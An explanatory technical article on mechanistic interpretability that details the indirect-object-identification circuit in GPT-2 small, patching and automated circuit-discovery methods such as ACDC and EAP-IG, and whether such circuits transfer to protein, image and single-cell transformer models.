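# Whether circuits found in text language models are a template for other domains

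## What a circuit is and what it would mean to reuse one

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's parts, and of the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour of the network. The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has since become the most-replicated task in circuit research, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits.

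GPT-2 small is a transformer, and so are many current models of images, proteins and cells. A researcher studying one of those models has to decide how much to expect from the findings on text. It might be sensible to look for the same kinds of attention heads, to look for a small set of heads of any kind, or to borrow only the methods. Distinguishing these quite different approaches requires some terminology.

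### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. In the protein models ESM-3 and ESM-C, the subjects of *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), each token is one amino acid in a protein's chain. Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the activity of genes in single cells, take genes as tokens. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tests both. Image models such as ViT-B and OpenCLIP, the subjects of *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), use small patches of a picture as tokens.

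Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Every layer contains several attention heads and one feed-forward block, the MLP. At each position, every head and every MLP adds a vector of its own to a running sum, the residual stream. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write the end result as a single sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

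$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{h} \Delta_h + \sum_{m} \Delta_m$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector, $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds and $\Delta_m$ is what MLP $m$ adds. Much of circuit research relies on this sum, because a researcher can remove or replace one term and then let the rest of the model run. Later terms change too, since each later part takes the running sum as its input, and researchers often want to study that effect.

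What a head adds comes from two separate operations, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At position $i$ the head's output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over all positions $j$ and determine how much the head draws from each position. The matrix product $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from those positions. Two heads can therefore attend to the same name and pass on different facts about it, such as the name itself or its place in the sentence. A plot of a head's attention shows only the weights, so it leaves out what the head copies.

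An MLP processes each position separately. MLPs have been harder to interpret than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they analyzed, and Wang and colleagues intervened only on heads, except when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, which left GPT-2 small unable to do the IOI task. So the IOI work mainly offers other fields an account of heads.

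The model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. In a demonstration from TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work, "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70 percent after a similar sentence about John, Mary and a bottle of milk. A single logit means little on its own, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore usually report the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. If the logit for "Mary" is 3 points higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is about 20 times as probable.

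GPT-2 small predicts the next token, so each position can use only the positions before it. ESM-3 and ESM-C learn to fill in masked (hidden) tokens using the context on both sides. This changes what researchers should look for. A head in a text model can find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy the word that followed it. In a masked protein model, the useful token is at the matching position in the other copy of a repeated segment, and that copy may come later in the chain.

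### Switching parts off and swapping them

To test whether a proposed circuit accounts for a model's behavior, researchers ablate, or switch off, everything outside it and measure how much of the behavior remains. The simplest method is to replace each part's output with zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on the output having its usual average size. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they instead replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would still have carried the information that a name is repeated, because every one of those sentences repeats a name. A third method is to replace the output with the value the same part had on one other input.

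That last kind of replacement is also the basis of activation patching, which measures how much a single part matters. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect. *Attribution Patching*, a tutorial on a faster variant of the method, uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean input, with "Mary" as the answer. The corrupted input has "Mary gave the bag to" in its second half, so the answer becomes "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the three runs that follow. With invented round numbers, they might come out like this:

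| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 18 | 15 | +3 |
| Corrupted input | 15 | 18 | −3 |
| Corrupted input, with one head's output from the clean run | 16 | 17 | −1 |

The patch moved the difference from −3 to −1, which is 2 of the 6 points that separate the two unpatched runs:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-1-(-3)}{3-(-3)} \approx 0.33$$

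A score of 1 means that patching this head alone restores the clean behaviour, and a score of 0 means that patching it has no effect. Repeating this for all 144 heads shows which ones carry the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

One can also patch corrupted values into the clean run, and the results may differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why with two toy cases. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, so patching corrupted values into the clean run misses both, while patching clean values into the corrupted run finds both. If the job needs both heads, the results are reversed. Patching clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

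The choice of input pair matters at least as much. A head that detects that a sentence is about giving has the same output in both of the sentences above, so patching it has no effect, however much the model depends on it. The way the input is corrupted also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda tried both replacing the repeated name and adding random noise to it, and the two methods picked out different heads within the same IOI circuit.

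This is probably the hardest part of the method to apply in other domains. Neat pairs of sentences are easy to write in English, but it is much less obvious what would correspond to "the other name" in a photograph of a zebra. Żukowska and colleagues use images in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. For proteins containing a repeated segment, Pomerants and colleagues leave the copy with the hidden amino acid unchanged and replace every amino acid in the other copy with the one that most readily takes its place in evolution. Both choices are reasonable, but others were available, and each would define a slightly different behaviour to explain.

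### From image models to text and back

Circuit research began with image models rather than text models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights between layers of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They could see how it builds a curve detector from simpler curve and line detectors, and how it recognises dogs' heads through separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing ones. Their circuits consisted of features, which are directions in a layer's activity that represent something recognisable, and the weights between them.

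They also proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that they had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks. If universality held in full, they suggested, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models. They also allowed for intermediate outcomes, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned from scratch, and much of the later evidence seems to fit that description.

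Olah also helped extend the programme to text. Elhage and colleagues began in 2021 with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and found attention heads that they named induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the predicted probability of that token coming next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked how these heads formed in 34 transformers of various sizes. The IOI circuit was published later that year.

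Taking circuits from text to images thus partly reverses the history, but the methods have changed. Olah and colleagues read algorithms off the weights between neurons, whereas the text researchers treat whole heads and MLPs as units and intervene on them or on the connections between them. Żukowska and colleagues note that interventional methods for finding circuits of connections had been developed only on language models, and they call the transfer to vision non-trivial because the inputs are so different.

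Wang and colleagues argued that a detailed account of one narrow task in one model should reveal phenomena that occur more widely. They compared it to the model organisms of biology, species such as the fruit fly that researchers study in detail because much of what they learn applies to other species. Their first check gave mixed results. GPT-2 medium, the next size up, also had a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to either of the two names.

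The comparison is weak in one respect. Flies and humans share ancestors, which is a reason to expect shared machinery before anyone has looked, but separately trained networks have no common descent. They may share an architecture, a way of learning, and perhaps some structure in their data. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what could justify extrapolating even from one language model to another, and lists five ways in which their circuits might correspond: they could perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. In an experiment on small language models that differed only in their random starting point, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at a very consistent time in training, but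 their location varied more, so there is little reason to expect a particular numbered head to do the same thing in another model.

Trott thinks induction heads are a good candidate for generalising because their function follows from the training task. Text repeats itself, and a model can use that repetition to predict tokens better. By that reasoning, induction heads are also likely in protein models, since proteins contain many repeated segments, but much less likely in a model of single cells, where the input lists each gene at most once.

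### Four things a template could be

"The same circuit" can also mean different things at different levels of description. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between a system's goal, the algorithm it uses and the physical or software implementation of that algorithm. A protein model and a text model might both complete a repeated sequence by finding the other copy and copying from it, but use different parts to do it. Whether text circuits are a template therefore depends on what one wants to reuse, and there are at least four candidates.

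The most modest thing to reuse is the search procedure, in which researchers build pairs of inputs, patch activations from one into the other, and keep the parts that affect the output. It carries over if it finds a small set of parts in the new domain that preserves most of the model's performance, and clearly more than a random set of the same size does. It fails if nobody can construct sensible counterfactual inputs, or if the resulting circuit changes with arbitrary choices in the method. Even if the procedure succeeds, the new circuit may look nothing like the one for the Mary and John sentences.

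A stronger claim is that few heads matter for any given task. A model that keeps working with only a small share of its heads would support this claim. Performance that declines gradually as heads are removed, with no group standing out, would count against it. So would results like one of Kendiukhov's on Geneformer. Removing the 50 heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation did not significantly worsen predictions of what happens when an experimenter suppresses a gene, whereas removing 20 heads at random worsened them slightly. This result counts most directly against ranking heads that way, and some other small set might still matter.

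One might also hope to reuse the list of head types, and expect to find induction heads, heads that attend to the previous token, and so on in a new model. A matching attention pattern is weak evidence that a head type has carried over. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that in Pythia, another text model, removing the heads with the right pattern for copying names improved accuracy on IOI by 7 percentage points, while removing the previous-token heads cut it by 82. (The name-copying heads did have some effect, since removing several groups together reversed the model's preference.) If the pattern can mislead on the same task in another language model, it can also mislead in a protein model. A head type has carried over when heads in the new model show the pattern, copy the expected information and damage performance on the task when removed. Finding that other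 kinds of components perform the task would be evidence against this.

Finally, the standard of proof could be reused. Wang and colleagues required their circuit to perform nearly as well as the whole model when everything else is ablated (faithfulness), to include everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and to contain no idle parts (minimality). These tests could be worth applying in other domains even if nothing else carries over, because exposing a false circuit in a cell model would still be useful. Evidence that the tests cannot separate good explanations from bad ones would count against them. Chen and colleagues raise a version of this worry for IOI. They found two sets of connections in GPT-2 small that each solve the task perfectly but share only 4.1 percent of their combined connections. If that is typical, passing the tests shows that a circuit can produce the behaviour,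 but not whether it is the only mechanism in the model that does.

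## How GPT-2 small picks the indirect object

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backward from the predicted name, looking at each step for heads that influenced the ones they had already identified. Their account is detailed enough for a head-by-head comparison with other models. But the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the circuit than for others, which matters to anyone using it as a template.

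### The task and the test sentences

Each test sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). Five positions matter: IO ("Mary"), S1 (the first "John"), S1+1 (the word after it, "went"), S2 (the second "John") and END (the final "to", where the model predicts the next word).

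Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates for such sentences. In most, one person gives the other an object, but in two the pair have a long argument and then one says something "to" the other. They filled the templates at random from 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects, using only single-token words so that positions would line up. Every template comes in two versions, with the repeated name either first or second in the opening clause.

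Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3 percent of the time. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which used a smaller pool of names, reports a similar difference of 3.73 and a higher logit for the right name on every prompt.

These figures only compare the two names. The right name's probability averaged 49 percent, leaving about half for other words. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let GPT-2 small continue 300 prompts and counted a success only when the next word was the right name. It succeeded on 79.7 percent. Most failures occurred when the object was "the keys", where GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts, against 19 of 255 with other objects. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi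 suspected interference from a feature for cryptographic keys, but removing that feature did not restore accuracy. Perhaps writers who mention keys often go on to say what they open. Either way, a logit difference between two names might not reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues knocked out heads by replacing their outputs with averages over three-name sentences built on the same templates, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". They averaged within each template because the word at a given position may be a name in one template and a conjunction in another. For patching, they used single three-name sentences.

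Such an average still contains what the sentences have in common, including the cue that a name should come next. So the circuit covers how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John, but not the mechanism that makes it produce a name at all. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a researcher who wants to include that mechanism should replace outputs with zero instead of an average.

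### Path patching

A head can affect the answer by writing a name directly into the final running sum or by passing information to a later head that writes the name. Ordinary activation patching measures both effects together, because the patch can change the output of every later part of the model. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure them separately.

The method needs an original sentence, its three-name counterpart, a sending head and a receiver. The receiver can be the final running sum, or one of the inputs to a later head. Each head has three such inputs. Its attention weights come from comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at every position it can use, and what it copies comes from a value vector at the positions it attends to. The procedure is as follows:

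1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the sending head its output from the three-name sentence and holding all other heads at their original outputs. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what arrives at the receiver. With all the other heads fixed, any change must have come from the sending head without passing through another head.
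4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, and average over more than 200 sentence pairs.

If the logit difference falls sharply, the route from sender to receiver matters for the task. A route counts as "direct" here even if it runs through one or more MLPs.

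This search and some knockouts produced seven classes of head. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers that logit |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turns the name movers' attention away from S1 |
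| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Provides the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Lets the induction heads find S1+1 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Takes over much of the copying when the name movers are missing |

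### The heads that write the name

When the receiver was the final running sum, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference. All three attend from END to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues checked this across 500 sentences and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). They also tested the copying without relying on attention. They took the running sum at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's $W_O W_V$ matrix, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. This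 is some of the best evidence in the account because it covers attention, copying and effect on the answer.

Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower the name's logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the training loss from mistakes.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a better explanation in *Copy Suppression* by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. This general-purpose behavior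 is unhelpful in IOI sentences because the right answer is a word that has already appeared, so the head lowers its logit too.

### Turning attention away from John

The name movers would copy "John" just as readily if they attended to it. They attend more to "Mary" because of their queries at END, so Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads into those queries. Four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, had a clear effect. When all four were patched together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four, called S-inhibition heads, attend from END to S2 with an average weight of 0.51, and what they copy from there affects where the name movers attend.

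It could be either of two things: the identity of the repeated name, or the place where that name first stood. To separate this token signal from the position signal, Wang and colleagues built altered sentences and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from them into the original. Replacing the names with random ones, in the same arrangement, keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal only, and making Mary the giver reverses both. Combinations of these changes gave the following logit differences:

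| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results to within an average of 7 percent of the baseline:

$$LD \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way, with 0 for a random name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. Reversing the position signal alone makes GPT-2 small prefer "John", even when the token signal still correctly identifies John as the repeated name.

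### Detecting the repetition

The S-inhibition heads do not attend to S1 directly, so information about its position has to reach S2 first. Patching paths into these heads' values revealed four earlier heads with sizeable effects. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, so they are called duplicate-token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads do.

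That second route depends on the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, because nothing in the word "went" itself matches "John". At "went", these heads attend one position back and add information about "John" to the running sum. When "John" appears again, the induction heads' queries match the keys at "went". Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which Wang and colleagues called "fuzzy", show weaker versions of the duplicate-token and induction patterns and act on the S-inhibition heads' keys.

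Wang and colleagues also tested the main heads on strings of random tokens repeated twice, where grammar plays no part. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. The two main duplicate-token heads were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token, and the two main induction heads were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy. But they did not run the weight checks that would have confirmed how the duplicate-token and induction heads work.

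An induction head normally raises the probability of whatever followed the current word last time, which here would be "went". In the IOI circuit, induction heads instead help to mark the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with the position signal altered, the damage was at least 88 percent of that from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8 percent of that effect. So a researcher could correctly identify an induction head in a protein model and still be wrong about what it contributes to a particular task.

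It was still unclear what "position" meant. Adding words to the start of a sentence made no difference, so Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads encode the distance between the two Johns. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a simpler answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained auxiliary networks to split the output of GPT-2 small's attention layers into features. The three features in layer 5 that mattered most for the task were all active on repeated names that had appeared earlier before or after the word "and".

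To test whether this was the signal, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from other sentences. These had new names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93 percent of the logit difference, measured against setting the outputs to zero. Outputs from sentences that differed from the original only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43 percent. Much of the apparent pointer to a position therefore depends on one English word, and it is hard to see what the equivalent of that word would be in a chain of amino acids.

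The broad division of labor has held up better. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which analyzes features instead of whole heads, recovers the name-mover, S-inhibition, induction and previous-token roles, mostly in the same heads. It also finds subtle differences between the circuits for the two name orders, which Wang and colleagues had averaged together.

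These names describe only what the heads do on one task. Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small have at least two unrelated functions. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, also copies digits and helps complete web addresses.

### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they knocked out all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads were now writing the name. Head 10.7, which normally reduces the logit difference more than any other head, now increased it slightly.

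They kept eight of these heads, using an admittedly arbitrary cutoff of a 2 percent effect. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors "John", and 9.7 attends to S2 and writes against the name there. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't be backups in the strict sense, because no name mover comes before layer 9 and knocking out the name movers therefore can't change what these two heads output.

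Wang and colleagues suggested that the model can compensate for missing name movers because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards robustness. Dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the compensation to the two negative name movers, which have less copying to suppress once the name movers are gone. They also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in models trained without dropout. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers stop copying it.

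Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no head needs to switch on. They shifted the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from their normal values toward their values on a sentence with the two names exchanged. Seven of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11 responded linearly, contributing more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakened. An emergency backup would instead do nothing at first and then activate abruptly. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope. Two of the remaining three heads barely responded, and the third, 11.10, responded linearly once they also controlled 10.7.

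On this account, the later heads already oppose the name movers in the undamaged model, and knocking out the name movers reduces that opposition. The gradual response is good evidence against a hidden switch, though ten heads on one task are a small sample. The name movers normally do most of the copying, but the 5 percent figure greatly understates their importance because other heads change their behavior when the name movers are knocked out.

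### Three tests of the circuit

Because of the backup heads, good performance alone could not show that the account was complete, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when all attention heads outside $C$ are knocked out and the MLPs keep running.

Faithfulness asks for a small gap between the circuit and the model:

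$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

Completeness asks whether the two stay close when both suffer the same damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit with just one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is that entire mechanism, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit unable to do the task, while the model can still do it with the other mechanism.

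Minimality asks whether each head $v$ in the circuit has a use. There should be some set $K$ of other heads for which removing $v$ as well makes a substantial difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Removing other heads first is necessary because similar heads can compensate for each other. For example, once the other three S-inhibition heads are gone, removing head 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24.

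Every head passed the minimality test, but the test required a change of only 1 percent of the original logit difference, and some of the backup heads barely exceeded that. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so head 9.6 passed even though removing it after the other two name movers slightly improved the circuit's performance, from 1.91 to 2.11.

Completeness was the hardest criterion to establish. The 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. But when they chose heads greedily, one at a time, to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, nearly the size of the entire original effect. The circuit therefore fails the most demanding version of the test. The subsets responsible mixed several classes of heads. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token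 head, and nobody could explain what that combination had exposed.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit, which shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. This circuit left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. When whole classes of heads were knocked out of both the full model and the simpler circuit, the model performed much better. Under the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly.

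The 87 percent figure also depends on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues found when they tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100 percent. Replacing outputs with values from a single three-name sentence instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating heads at every position instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them. Even with the same method, scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average can be far off on a particular sentence. Comparing a percentage from a protein or image model with Wang and colleagues' 87 percent would mean little unless the ablations were the same.

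The account did predict a weakness in the model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time. When the added sentence was about John instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4 percent of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and they had not worked out everything the heads do on these passages.

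The largest omission is the MLPs. Knocking out any single one after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model scored the wrong name higher. Removing only the first layer's MLP had a similar effect. The 26 heads therefore rely on 12 working MLPs to reach 87 percent, and what the MLPs contribute remains unexplained.

### Two ways to count the circuit

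Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1 percent of the model, although it includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18 percent. They get the lower figure by counting pairs of a head and a position, because each head in the circuit has a role at one position, such as END or S2, and their tests knock out the same head at all other positions. A sentence of about 16 tokens has roughly 2,300 such pairs, and 26 of them make 1.1 percent.

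The 18 percent figure is more useful for judging how much of a model's attention a task involves, because the smaller figure depends on the length of the input. In a protein 300 amino acids long, a circuit of 26 heads, each at one position, would make up 0.06 percent of the head-position pairs in a model with 144 heads, but it would be no simpler.

Other counts reflect different ideas of what belongs in the circuit. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, list 18 heads in six groups for the same task and model, which is the number left without the eight backup heads. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, swapped in head outputs from another sentence and found that the smallest set that carried the answer across had three heads. This requirement is much easier to meet than Wang and colleagues' because all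 the other heads keep working normally.

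## How circuits are found automatically and what the methods need

Wang and colleagues chose each round of path patching by hand, based on the previous round's results, which is slow even for one task in a small model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that several research projects had followed much the same routine. Researchers pick a behaviour, some prompts that elicit it and a measure of success. They decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and MLPs. Then they patch repeatedly to remove the parts that don't matter for the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

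### Removing connections one at a time

ACDC treats the model as a graph. Heads and MLPs are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. The algorithm works backward from the output:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store every node's output.
2. Start with a circuit that contains all the edges, and go to the last node.
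3. Take one edge into that node and replace what it carries with the counterfactual value.
4. If the model's predictions barely change, delete the edge, so that it carries the counterfactual value from then on. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for the other edges into that node, then move to the node before it, and continue back to the input.

"Barely change" has an exact meaning. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the circuit so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without the edge. ACDC deletes the edge if

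$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of predicted probabilities lies from another, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Since earlier deletions stay in force, each edge faces a different model from the one before, and in one of their experiments the order of the edges affected the result.

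ACDC's best result came from the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small prefers two-digit endings above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found by hand that attention heads pick up the starting year and that MLPs in late layers raise the scores of later years. The counterfactual prompts use a starting year that ends in 01, which rules out almost no endings. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

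ACDC had more trouble with the IOI circuit. When it scored edges by the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers, because removing a head that hurts performance never lowers that difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the manually found circuits probably contain mistakes, so matching them is imperfect evidence that ACDC works.

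### Estimating the effects with gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges, a method now known as edge attribution patching (EAP). If an edge carries $a$ on the clean input and $a'$ on the counterfactual one, the estimated change in the metric $L$ is

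$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The gradient on the right is the rate at which $L$ changes as $a$ moves away from its clean value. One backward pass gives this rate for every edge, so the whole search takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The formula assumes that the rate stays the same all the way from $a$ to $a'$. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the activation is one number, 4 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual. In one invented model the logit difference is $0.75a$. In another it rises by 3 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Patching lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0 in both, but attribution patching detects this only in the first:

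| | Straight line | Flat above $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of patching | −3 | −3 |
| Gradient at $a = 4$ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Attribution patching estimate | −3 | 0 |
| Average gradient at $a$ = 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Estimate from the average gradient | −3 | −2.4 |

The flat case is called saturation. Attention can saturate when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. A small change to the head's query then does nothing, though a large one might move the weight elsewhere. The last two rows show the usual fix, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With more points, the estimate approaches −3.

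Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this repair with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two inputs (the vectors that enter the first layer) instead of blending each activation separately, so each step gives gradients for all the edges together. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

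Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and counterfactual outputs, $z_v$ is the receiver's input, and $z$ and $z'$ are the two sets of embeddings. Five steps were enough in practice. Blending also makes KL divergence usable as the metric. Plain EAP can't use it because the divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact, so its gradient there is zero.

In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG improved on EAP most on tasks such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". EAP's circuits for that task preserved none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this problem by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. On greater-than, it raised faithfulness by only about 0.1. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

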